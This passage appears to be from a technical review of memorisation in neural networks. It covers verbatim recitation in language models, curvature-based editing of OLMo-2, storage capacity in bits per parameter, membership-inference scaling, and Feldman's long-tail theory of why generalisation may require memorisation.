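It is also doubtful whether recollection is a separate process. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) trained convolutional networks to sort samples into categories like these. A scheme that merged reconstruction with recollection scored 83.1, while one that merged recitation with reconstruction scored 78.9. By this measure, recollected text was more like text guessed from a template than like heavily repeated text.

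Models can memorise random strings, as the canary experiments showed, but they memorise fluent prose more readily, even though random strings resemble nothing else in the data. Huang and colleagues tested this by training on 100 recent web passages and on the same passages with their tokens shuffled. In all but one of the checkpoints tested, the model reproduced longer stretches of the originals. Checkpoints from later in training also reproduced more than earlier ones after the same number of exposures. Prashanth and colleagues likewise found that rare tokens make recollection less likely.

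### Forecasting what a large model will memorise

Ideally, a developer would know which passages are at risk of being memorised before paying for a full training run. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman and colleagues (2023) tried to predict this for Pythia by extrapolating from cheaper trial runs. They concentrated on recall, the share of the large model's memorised passages that the forecast identified. A false alarm leads the developer to delete one passage unnecessarily, but a miss may leave a private record in the model.

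Small models don't memorise every passage that larger ones do. Carlini and colleagues list passages that GPT-J completes perfectly, while smaller models in the same family produce fluent text on the same theme. Prashanth and colleagues used statistics to predict memorisation from features such as the number of duplicates and the model's perplexity on the passage. Their predictions improved when they fitted a separate formula for each of their three categories of memorisation, because the importance of the features varied between categories.

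### How repetition turns into recitation

At each position in a passage, the training loss is −log p, where p is the model's probability for the correct next token. Before converting its outputs to probabilities, the model has a raw score for every token. The slope of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is p − 1, so a gradient step pushes that score up in proportion to 1 − p. It pushes every other token's score down in proportion to that token's own probability. (The step acts on the weights, so the scores move only approximately this way.)

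During training, a token to which the model already assigns a probability near 1 causes almost no change to the weights. Most of the change comes from tokens to which the model assigns a low probability, such as a name or the digits of a phone number.

Suppose the correct token starts with a probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and each exposure triples the odds. After four exposures its probability is 45%. After five it is 71%, and greedy decoding will choose it. Now suppose that training on other text halves the odds between exposures. The odds then grow only 1.5 times from one exposure to the next, and the token needs ten exposures to become more likely than all the alternatives combined. If the other training cuts the odds to a third, each gain is lost before the next exposure. A larger corpus puts more text between copies, which may be why it weakens memorisation. A passage that appears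 only early in training can fade over the rest of the run.

Greedy decoding reproduces a passage if each of its tokens is the model's most likely prediction given the tokens before it. Each correct token restores the context from training, which makes the next correct token the most likely. If another token scores higher at any position, the output departs from the passage. Ordinary prose has fewer such positions than shuffled text, because grammar and common phrasing make many of its tokens predictable. A better language model can predict more tokens this way and has fewer left to memorise, which fits the finding that later checkpoints memorise longer passages.

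### Searching for memorised text in the weights

If a passage were stored in a few neurons, a developer could delete those neurons and leave the rest of the model alone. Researchers have tried to locate memorised text, with mixed results. According to Huang and colleagues, some studies traced verbatim text to the MLP layers, which process each token's representation separately, and others to attention heads, which carry information between tokens.

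Huang and colleagues ran their own search on models that had memorised inserted passages. They gave a model the prompt that triggers a recitation, then replaced its internal representation of one prompt token, at one layer, with the representation from an unrelated text. If the next token of the recitation changed, that token depended on the representation they had replaced.

Many tokens in the recitation did not depend on the prompt, and the proportion that did decreased as the recitation went on. If the prompt unlocked the whole passage, every token should have depended on it. The researchers infer that the model produces the remaining tokens by ordinary language modelling. The experiment does not quite establish this, because a later token might instead depend on the memorised words just before it. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with storage in one place.

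Attempts to delete memorised text support the same conclusion. Huang and colleagues tested unlearning methods, which try to make a trained model forget chosen passages, by prompting from different positions in each passage. After one method, gradient ascent, the average exact match grew from 19 tokens to 35 when they changed the position. The methods had mostly just blocked one way of prompting for the text, and they also made the models worse at ordinary language.

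### Separating memorised from shared directions

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for directions in the weights rather than for neurons. A direction is a particular combination of changes to many weights. The loss has high curvature along a direction if a small move that way makes the loss rise steeply.

Earlier work had found that the loss on a single memorised example is sharply curved, because a small disturbance stops the network from reproducing the example. But each memorised example is sensitive to different directions, so their curvature mostly averages out over many examples, and the directions used for memorisation look flat. Directions that many inputs share stay curved in the average. Merullo and colleagues therefore expected to find memorised text in the flat directions.

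Calculating the full curvature of a large network is impractical, so they used an approximation called K-FAC:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of training text through the model. For each weight matrix W, record the activations coming in and the gradients coming back.
2. Find the main directions of variation in each: u₁, u₂, … with strengths λ₁, λ₂, … for the gradients, and v₁, v₂, … with strengths μ₁, μ₂, … for the activations.
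3. Write W as a sum of components Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where the number Cᵢⱼ is the size of the component. Its estimated curvature is λᵢμⱼ.
4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and set the others to zero.

They applied this to OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Before any editing, memorised text activated the flattest half of the directions in one layer 23% more strongly than other text did. They then edited the MLP weights in three late layers, keeping 60% of the curvature. Exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 3.4% on memorised training passages and from 99.9% to 16.1% on a set of famous quotations. A rival method that trains on examples of text to forget left 60% of the quotations intact, since they were not among its examples.

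The edit also raised perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8, and it damaged some abilities much more than others:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from the weights alone | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model followed exactly the same reasoning as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It recalled common facts, such as a country's largest city, almost as well as before, but its accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the arithmetic errors arise either because the model may have memorised the sums or because exact calculation may need its own narrowly used directions. In either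 case, the flat directions hold useful information as well as unwanted text.

The method worked best on an image classifier. The researchers had given 10% of its training images random labels, which the network could learn only by memorising them. After the edit, it repeated the wrong label for 3.5% of those images, down from 81.6%, and gave the true label for 66.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

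The case for using curvature is weaker for language models. A simpler edit, which drops the smallest components of a weight matrix without measuring curvature, did about as well as the curvature method on the 7-billion-parameter model. It left 3.0% of the training passages and 17.5% of the quotations memorised, with slightly lower perplexity. The curvature method's advantage on the quotations was clearer in a 1-billion-parameter model.

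Curvature is also a poor guide to individual examples in image generators. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measured the curvature of the loss with respect to the image rather than the weights. This curvature began to differ between training images and new images at about the point where a model began to memorise, but it did not predict how often the model would copy a given image.

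Merullo and colleagues suppressed memorised passages in OLMo-2 but do not claim to have erased them, and they warn that the passages are likely to resurface if someone trains the model further. They also needed labelled examples of memorised text to choose which layers to edit.

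## How much can a network store?

Larger models reproduce more of their training text, but a network of a given size can store only a limited amount. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured that limit in bits.

Morris and colleagues treat memorisation as compression. If a trained model can be used to encode a text in fewer bits than a reference model that captures only the general patterns of such text, the trained model must hold information about that text in particular. They chose this approach over an extraction test partly because a model can output a text that it has not memorised.

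### Memorisation as compression

The entropy H(X) is the average number of bits that the best possible code needs to write down X. H(X | Y) is the number it needs when the reader already has Y. Let X be the training data, M the trained model, and R a reference that captures how such data arises in general. Then:

total memorisation = H(X) − H(X | M)

unintended memorisation = H(X | R) − H(X | R, M)

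generalisation = total memorisation − unintended memorisation

The first line measures all the information the model holds about the data, including spelling and grammar. The second takes that general knowledge as given and measures only what the model adds to it. "Unintended memorisation" is broader here than in *The Secret Sharer*, because it covers a famous speech as well as a stranger's card number.

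Entropies are averages over all the datasets and models that could have arisen, whereas an investigator has one dataset and one model. Morris and colleagues therefore turn to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. No procedure can compute that length in general, so they approximate it with probabilities. A model that gives a text x the probability p(x) can encode it in about −log₂ p(x) bits, which is its log-perplexity. For a reader who has both models, they take whichever code is shorter:

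memorised bits of x ≈ max(0, log₂ p_M(x) − log₂ p_R(x))

If the reference needs 60 bits to encode a sentence containing a phone number and the trained model needs 25, the trained model has memorised 35 bits of it. If the trained model needs 70 bits, the score is zero.

A score of zero does not rule out memorisation. A small model might save 15 bits on a name it has memorised but lose 20 bits on the rest of the passage because it predicts English less well than the reference model does. The passage would then score zero.

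### Random strings

As with canaries, any bits a model saves on random data must come from memorisation. Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style transformers with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters on sequences of 64 tokens, choosing each token at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704 bits.

When the training set was small, a model memorised all of it, and each extra sequence added 704 bits to the total memorised. Once the training set passed a certain size, the total stopped rising. The researchers took this plateau as the model's capacity, which grew in proportion to the number of parameters. Capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter for models with 16-bit weights (half precision) and 3.83 for models with 32-bit weights (full precision), so doubling the space for each weight raised it by only 9%. At the usual round figure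 of 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a million parameters can hold about 5,100 of these sequences.

These figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the weights that would store the most. They also depend on how long the model is trained. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the measurement by training all the weights of a 2.2-million-parameter model on random sequences. They got 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000, when the figure was still rising slowly.

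### Real text

In their natural-language experiment, Morris and colleagues split web pages from FineWeb, a public training set, into 64-token sequences and removed duplicates. They trained models of many sizes on datasets of many sizes. Their reference model was larger and predicted such text better.

Unintended memorisation rose with the size of the dataset until the model reached capacity, and then fell. As the dataset grows, patterns shared by many sequences replace stored details of individual ones, because a pattern that helps with thousands of sequences saves far more bits in the same limited space than the details of any one of them.

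Part of the fall comes from how the score is calculated. A sequence scores zero if the model encodes it less efficiently than the reference does, and on large datasets this was true of the small models for a typical training sequence. The curve therefore shows that the average sequence leaves less trace as the dataset grows, but a score of zero does not prove that no trace remains.

### Double descent

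More training data usually lowers a model's loss on new text, called the test loss. In double descent, the test loss instead falls, rises for a while and then falls again. Morris and colleagues found that the test loss rose as the dataset approached the model's capacity and fell quickly once the dataset exceeded it.

The researchers could locate the turning point because they had measured both the dataset's size and the model's capacity in bits. They estimated the size from how far the reference model could compress the dataset, and the capacity from the experiment on random strings. They theorise that when a model lacks room to store every example separately, it has to share information between examples, which leads to generalisation. The experiment shows where the turning point is but does not directly test this mechanism.

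### Grokking

The 2025 abstract also says that "grokking" begins when a model's capacity fills. The word normally means that a model training on a fixed dataset starts to do well on new examples long after it gets nearly all its training examples right. Morris and colleagues instead compared separate models trained on datasets of different sizes. The abstract of the 2026 version, *How much can language models memorize?*, still reports the finding but doesn't use the word.

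In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) tested the connection between capacity and grokking in the usual sense. They trained small transformers on half of all possible division problems in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round at a prime p as hours wrap round at 12. A model could store the answers one by one or learn the rule, but only the rule would help with the other half of the problems.

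Capacity alone does not determine whether a model stores the answers first and generalises later, since many models with more than enough room to store them generalised at once. For p = 107, the training answers amount to about 38,400 bits. A model with 137,000 parameters had an estimated capacity of almost three times that, yet it generalised without delay in at least one of its ten runs.

Song and Ye explain this by comparing how quickly a model memorises the training answers with how quickly it learns the underlying rule. Larger models do both faster, but memorisation speeds up more steeply with size. Small models therefore learn the rule before they finish memorising the answers, while larger ones memorise first and learn the rule later, a delay known as grokking. The model size at which the two measured times are equal predicted where consistent grokking began, although it was typically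 about 48% too high.

Grokking in this experiment therefore needs a model with spare capacity, whereas the improvement on web text came once the data exceeded the model's capacity. The two results are compatible but concern different events.

The time needed to memorise random labels depended mainly on f, the fraction of the model's capacity that the dataset would fill:

epochs to memorise ≈ 12.1 × e^(11.1 f)

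By this formula, a dataset that fills a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 epochs and one that fills half takes about 3,100. This would help explain why larger models often memorise the same data faster.

Networks also memorise faster with practice. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained models on 100,000 random strings of 100 binary digits, then replaced them all with new ones. Accuracy dropped to chance but recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some of the new strings after a single presentation. The strings had no patterns in common, so the model must have acquired a reusable way of storing sequences.

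### Why other experiments give other figures

Experiments on random data give quite different capacities. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest model that could learn a whole set of random facts. Each fact linked two entities by a relation, as "capital of" links Paris and France.

| Study | What the model had to store | Bits per parameter |
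|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Random token sequences | 3.95 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | 3.51–3.83 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts (sets of 1,560 or more) | 2.04–2.19 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random binary strings of unequal frequency | 0.5–1 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | 0.785 |

The estimates vary partly because the tasks differed. Song and Ye gave each model a random four-token input and asked for a single label, which carried about 6.8 bits. The model had to tell thousands of inputs apart, but only the labels counted towards its score. Morris and colleagues counted every token in their sequences. Nguyen and colleagues counted a string as fully stored once the model predicted 90% of its digits, and ignored strings below that threshold.

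Training settings also differ. Song and Ye used strong weight decay and dropout, which may both make exact storage harder, but the study did not measure how much of the gap either one accounts for. Repetition also matters. Basareh and colleagues cite earlier work by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who found that models stored about 2 bits per parameter when they saw each fact 1,000 times and 1 bit when they saw it 100 times. In their own experiments, Basareh and colleagues needed much larger models to store the same facts because they tuned only the learning rate and batch size.

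Tan and colleagues found that architecture also affects how many bits each parameter stores. They tested LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. Adapters of about 37,000 parameters stored 3.06 bits per parameter when attached to the MLP layers and 2.03 when attached to the attention layers. Across all their LoRA adapters on that small model, the range was 2.0 to 3.4.

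The choice of which parameters to count can greatly change the answer. In the largest experiment by Basareh and colleagues, with 49,920 facts, the table that represents each entity and relation as a list of numbers held 99% of the parameters. The model stored 2.18 bits per parameter with the table included, and about 152 without it. A figure such as 3.6 bits per parameter therefore applies only to one family of models under one training recipe, and a different recipe could easily halve it.

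A model may also store less than its capacity. Tan and colleagues planted random two-digit codes in the data for a question-answering task. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the codes' bits. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards the model when one of its own attempts is correct, stored none of them, because the model hardly ever guessed a code correctly.

### A scaling law for membership inference

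The ratio of data to capacity also affects how easily an attacker can tell whether a text was in the training set. Morris and colleagues used a simple attack that guesses "yes" when the model's loss on the text is low. They scored it by F1, which combines how many of the "yes" guesses are right with how many of the training texts the attack finds. In their tests, 0.5 is the level of guessing and 1 is perfect. The results fitted an S-shaped curve:

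F1 ≈ ½ × (1 + c₁ σ(c₂ (D/C + c₃)))

D is the size of the dataset, C is the model's capacity, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the c's are fitted constants, of which c₂ is negative. When the dataset is small relative to capacity, F1 is close to 1, and as the dataset grows it falls towards 0.5. (The paper prints the ratio as C/D, which would make larger datasets easier to attack and contradicts its own results.)

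They tested the law on GPT-2 models with about 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters, much larger than the models they had used to fit it. They chose dataset sizes for which it predicted scores of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55. The smaller model scored 0.98, 0.66 and 0.53, and the larger one 0.96, 0.71 and 0.55. The law was least accurate for the middle prediction, where the curve is steepest.

The attack's score of 0.55 on the larger model corresponds to 171 million training sequences, or about 7 tokens per parameter. Many current models are trained on hundreds of tokens per parameter or more, so the law predicts that this attack will do no better than guessing on a typical passage. That prediction assumes text without duplicates, and it does not cover a stronger attack or a passage repeated hundreds of times in the training data.

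### What the average means for a single book

Take a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter it can store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 GB. Spread evenly over the training data, that is about 0.002 bits per token, far too little to reproduce anything. (This extrapolates from models of at most 20 million parameters, so it is a rough estimate.)

A model can use more of its capacity for some texts than for others, and a single text needs very little. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured how well language models predict text when they can see thousands of preceding characters. With that context, web text could be encoded in under half a bit per character, or about 2.4 bits per token at 4.79 characters to a token. A novel of 100,000 tokens would then take 240,000 bits, or 30 kilobytes,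 and the model would have room for 120,000 such novels if it stored nothing else.

A novel may be harder to predict than web text and so need more bits per token. But even at 17 bits per token, enough to specify any token from a vocabulary of about 130,000 without prediction, the novel would take only 0.006% of the network's capacity.

The total limits how much a model can hold. At 2.4 bits per token, 28.8 billion bits would cover 12 billion tokens, or 0.08% of the training data, and the model also needs space for grammar and general facts. Nobody could recover most of the training set from such a model. The earlier estimate that at least 1% of The Pile is extractable from GPT-J is consistent with such a limit. One per cent of The Pile is about 8 billion characters, which comes to 4 billion bits at half a bit each. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, has an estimated capacity of 21.6 billion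 bits.

The average amount a model memorises within its storage limit does not show which texts it has kept. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) found that memorisation varied widely between books, and that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost word for word.

Text that differs from most of the training data, like text that is repeated often, can take up more than its share of a model's capacity. Morris and colleagues trained a model on about 260,000 sequences of mostly English text and found that nearly all of its twenty most memorised sequences contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The model could reproduce one Japanese sequence in full from its first token. Patterns learned from English are little use for predicting such text, so the model has to store more of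 it outright. A company could therefore truthfully report an average of 0.002 bits per token for a model that contains an entire novel or a private letter, and only a test on that particular text would reveal it.

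## Does good generalisation require memorisation?

A network's capacity limits how much it can memorise, but that limit does not show whether memorising less would make its predictions worse. Memorisation may be only a by-product of current training methods, in which case a better method might remove it without reducing accuracy. But if accurate prediction depends on memorisation, every defence will reduce accuracy to some extent. Most work on this question uses image classifiers, because each image has a single label, which makes memorisation easy to define.

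### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, after replacing every label with a random one. A picture of a frog then gives no clue to its label, so a network can get the training labels right only by memorising them. Three types of network did so almost perfectly, with the same training settings as for the real labels:

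| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, real labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| One hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. Networks also fitted images of pure noise.

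These results undermined the usual explanation of why networks generalise. For a classifier with two classes, the standard theory gives a guarantee of this form:

test error ≤ training error + complexity + a small term that shrinks with more data

The complexity term measures how well networks of that type can fit random labels. If they can fit every possible labelling, the term is close to its maximum of 1, and the guarantee allows a test error of 100%. Yet the same networks did well on test data when trained on real labels. Regularisation, or restraining the network during training, does not explain this either. Weight decay and random cropping of the images raised the Inception network's test accuracy only from 85.8% to 89.1%. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats the result as a puzzle for the view that models generalise because they come from a simple class.

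### The label memorisation score

Random labels show that a network can memorise, but not that it gains anything by memorising real ones. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that it often does. The argument rests on a score for how far a model's prediction on a training example depends on having seen that example:

mem(i) = Pr[a model trained on all the data predicts label yᵢ] − Pr[a model trained without example i predicts yᵢ]

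The probabilities are calculated over the randomness of training, such as the starting weights. If 90% of networks trained with a photograph label it correctly, and only 20% of those trained without it do, its score is 0.7. A typical photograph scores close to zero, because the network can learn to label it from the other images. The counterfactual score for documents is the same subtraction, but with accuracy on the document's tokens instead of accuracy on a label.

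The score's average over the training set has the same expected value as the gap between training and test accuracy. The small Inception network labelled every training image correctly and 85.8% of the test images, so its average score should be about 0.14. A network that fits its training data perfectly but makes mistakes on new data must have memorised some labels.

### The long-tail theorem

Feldman treats the data as a mixture of subpopulations. A class such as "bird" contains many species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few of these combinations are common, but many are rare, and the rare ones, called the long tail, together make up a large share of the data. Feldman assumes that a learner does not know in advance how frequent each subpopulation is, and often cannot label one correctly until it has seen an example from it. An example is a singleton if it is the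 only one from its subpopulation in the training set.

A learner that gets a singleton's label wrong will also mislabel new examples from the same subpopulation, so its error rises by that subpopulation's frequency. The learner does not know this frequency, but its expected value is

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here n is the number of training examples and α is the frequency of a subpopulation chosen at random. The factor α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ is proportional to the chance that the subpopulation appears exactly once in the training set, and the extra α in the numerator is the chance that the next example comes from it. Feldman proves that

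expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of singletons the learner gets wrong

The benchmark is the best performance any algorithm could achieve with the same training set. The optimal algorithm predicts the observed label for each example it has seen and makes its best guess for the rest.

Feldman calculates τ₁ for a Zipf distribution, in which the kth most common subpopulation is 1/k as frequent as the first. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/n. If 10,000 of the examples are singletons and this value applies, a learner that guesses their labels from ten equally likely classes gets about 9,000 wrong, which adds 9,000 × 0.47/50,000, or 8.5 percentage points, to its error. In the Zipf distribution, about 17% of the examples are singletons, and Feldman puts the added error at about 7 points, on top of an unavoidable error of about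 15%.

### Why a learner stores outliers too

Many singletons are not worth memorising, because their subpopulations are so rare that a similar example is unlikely to appear again. A learner that has seen only one example from each subpopulation cannot tell these singletons from the useful ones.

One of Feldman's examples, worked out for a training set of 50,000, shows how much memorising singletons (the only training examples from their subpopulations) can matter. Half of the data comes from 25,000 subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in 50,000. The other half comes from 1.25 billion subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in 2.5 billion. The training set will contain roughly 9,200 singletons from the first group and 25,000 from the second. If there are two possible labels and the learner guesses on all the singletons, its error rises by about 9.2 percentage points, almost entirely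 because of the 9,200. A learner that knew the frequencies could ignore the 25,000 with almost no increase in error, but without that knowledge its best option is to memorise all 34,200.

The same reasoning applies to some mislabelled examples. The learner should fit a singleton's label if it is more likely to be correct than any other label, even though some such labels will be wrong. When a subpopulation has many examples, the learner can infer the correct label from the others, and memorising a wrong one can harm generalisation.

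The theorem matters only if many subpopulations have frequencies near 1/n. If every subpopulation is either much more common or much rarer, a learner can ignore the singletons and lose almost no accuracy. Feldman cites studies of image datasets whose subpopulation frequencies follow a long tail, but the size of the effect has to be measured for each dataset.

For photographs, the theorem also assumes that a model that mislabels a training image tends to mislabel similar images. Without this assumption, fitting the training images would not be necessary, because the same photograph hardly ever occurs twice and someone could change any trained classifier's answers on the exact training images without affecting its accuracy on new ones. Feldman shows that the assumption holds for linear classifiers in high dimensions if the subpopulations are distinct enough, and expects it to hold for deep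 networks.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, object that this line of work does not distinguish valid rare examples from errors. They describe earlier tests that may separate the two after training, such as checking whether several different models agree on an example. Where these tests work, a developer could remove some of the useless examples, and under the theorem a model would no longer need to store them.

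### Measuring influence on real images

Estimating Feldman's score directly would take millions of training runs for a set of 50,000 images, because each image has to be left out many times. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found a cheaper way:

1. Draw thousands of random subsets, each containing 70% of the training images, and train a network on each.
2. For each training image, take the accuracy on that image of the networks that had it, and subtract the accuracy of those that did not. This is its memorisation score.
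3. Make the same comparison for each test image. The difference is the training image's influence on that test image.

Every network contributes to the estimate for every image, so 2,000 networks were enough for ImageNet and 4,000 for each of two smaller datasets. Influence functions are an alternative that avoids retraining by using the curvature of the loss to approximate the effect of removing an example. Usynin and colleagues advise against them when there is enough compute to retrain, because their estimates correlate poorly with the true effect in deep networks.

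About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Feldman and Zhang found that the high-scoring images they inspected were a mixture of mislabelled or ambiguous pictures and unusual but valid ones. Removing the 32% lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for the same number of random images. The memorised images therefore contributed more to accuracy than average, but only slightly, considering that they also included most of the errors and oddities.

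The long-tail theory also implies that many memorised images should each help with a few similar test images. Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 points:

| | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
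| Test images in the pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images influenced by only one training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

MNIST has many examples of each digit and little variety, so it has a short tail and few pairs. On CIFAR-100, removing the training images in these pairs (at most 1,015 out of 50,000) lowered test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the 888 paired test images alone, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. These training images mainly helped the model classify particular test images that resembled them.

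Some of the pairs reflect the makeup of the datasets more than how networks learn. When the influence was above 0.4, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same series of photographs. More than 80% of the pairs had a lower influence, and in most of those the images looked very similar but came from different series.

Feldman and Zhang also tried to save time by training only the final layer of a network, using features from a network already trained on all the images. With this method, 38 images had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks. The features already contained the memorisation, so a developer could not remove it by retraining the last layer.

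### Suppressing memorisation while keeping the data

Removing an image takes away everything the network could have learned from it, including features the image shares with others. The removal experiments therefore cannot show how well a network would generalise if it trained on the same images but memorised less.

In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly. They gave every training image an extra, random label and added an output layer to predict it from the network's internal features. The layer can succeed only if those features identify individual images. On ImageNet it reached about 70% accuracy, although the rest of the network had been trained only on the real labels. They then penalised the network whenever the layer succeeded, which pushed the network towards features that many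 images share.

The penalty's effect depended on the data. On ImageNet, it raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, which has fewer than half as many images per class, it lowered test accuracy, and a second type of network gave the same result. When the researchers trained on smaller portions of ImageNet, the penalty stopped helping, even though the network memorised more of the smaller sets. On a version of ImageNet with very few examples in some classes, the penalised network could no longer recognise those classes. These results fit Feldman's account, in which memorisation helps most where examples are scarce.

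On a version of ImageNet with added wrong labels, a penalty that discourages memorisation improved accuracy substantially. Networks can therefore memorise too much, and reducing memorisation sometimes makes them more accurate.

The ImageNet gain does not quite show that a network can do better with less memorisation overall, because the penalty acted on the last layer and memorisation increased in several of the earlier ones. When Becker and colleagues applied the penalty to all twelve layers, they suppressed memorisation throughout, but test accuracy did not improve.

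### Is memorisation useful or merely harmless?

Research on benign overfitting offers another explanation of why networks fit their training data perfectly and still generalise. A model with far more parameters than it needs can fit a wrong label by changing its predictions only in a tiny region around that example. Few new examples fall in that region, so the wrong label causes few errors. On this account, memorisation reduces accuracy only slightly but need not bring any benefit, and a developer could in principle prevent it without making the model less accurate.

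Feldman argues that research on benign overfitting explains why classifiers can fit their training data perfectly without harm, but not why the best classifiers do so. On the problems this research analyses, other algorithms do just as well without fitting every example. Benign overfitting is compatible with Feldman's own explanation, and a single network may memorise some examples that help it and others that make no difference. The high-influence pairs, in which memorising one photograph raises accuracy on a similar one by 15 percentage points or more, are evidence that some memorisation helps, since benign overfitting does not explain such gains.

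Devansh Arpit and colleagues reported in 2017 that regularisation can make a network much worse at fitting random labels while hardly affecting its accuracy on real ones, and concluded that learning does not need memorisation. Feldman points out that nearly all of their regularised networks still fitted the real training labels almost perfectly, but had test accuracy of at most 78%. Such a wide gap between training and test accuracy means the networks had memorised many real labels. The experiment supports the weaker conclusion that a network can learn without being able to memorise a whole dataset of random labels.

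Memorised details may also be useful in combination. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) analyses a mathematical model in which a learner that has memorised all its training data can still handle new combinations of rare features, including features it saw only a few times.

### When a model must store irrelevant details

Memorising a photograph's label in a 1,000-class problem reveals little about the photograph, because the label carries at most 10 bits. But in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) proved that for some tasks an accurate model must store whole examples, whatever the learning algorithm or type of model.

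In one task, each example is a string of d bits from one of many clusters. Each cluster fixes the values of a small, secret set of positions, and all the other bits are random. The learner sees about one example from each cluster and must then say which cluster a new string belongs to.

Suppose there are 10,000 positions and a cluster fixes 400 of them. Two strings from that cluster agree on all 400 and on about half of the other 9,600, for a total of about 5,200 matches. Unrelated strings agree on about 5,000, give or take 50. The difference is four times the usual random variation, so a learner that has kept the whole training string can usually pick out the right cluster, even among many. If it keeps only 1,000 positions, the right cluster gives about 520 matches and a wrong one about 500, give or take 16, so some wrong clusters will often match better than the right one.

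Only 4% of the positions matter, but the learner cannot tell which ones from a single example. It therefore has to keep most of the string, and 96% of what it keeps is irrelevant. Brown and colleagues prove that any learner close to the best achievable accuracy must store an amount of information proportional to nd, the size of the entire training set. This holds even after they subtract everything the model has learned about the clusters.

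Their other task is a simplified form of language modelling. Each subpopulation has its own random reference string. The learner sees one opening portion of it, of random length, and must later predict the bit that follows another opening portion. It cannot know which bit it will need, so it has to keep nearly all of them. In the version without noise, with a single subpopulation, a learner whose error is within ε of the lowest possible must store at least

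((d + 1)/2) × (1 − h(2ε)) bits

where (d + 1)/2 is the average length of the training example and h is the binary entropy function, h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). For an ε of one percentage point, h(0.02) is about 0.14, so the learner must keep about 86% of the example.

These theorems concern how much information a model holds, not whether someone could extract it efficiently. Brown and colleagues tested extraction separately by training small classifiers on artificial data from the cluster task. Simple black-box attacks, such as searching for the input that the model assigned to a chosen cluster with the highest probability, recovered over 97% of the singletons' bits on average.

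The proofs assume that subpopulations are independent, so examples from one do not help the learner with another. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this greatly simplifies real language and images. They expect weaker results to hold without the assumption if examples mix useful and irrelevant information and the learner cannot tell which is which.

### How the need shrinks as data grow

The theorems by Brown and colleagues depend on subpopulations with a single example. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, analysed the case where the learner sees n examples from the same cluster. They measure excess memorisation, the information a model holds about its training examples beyond what it has learned about the cluster.

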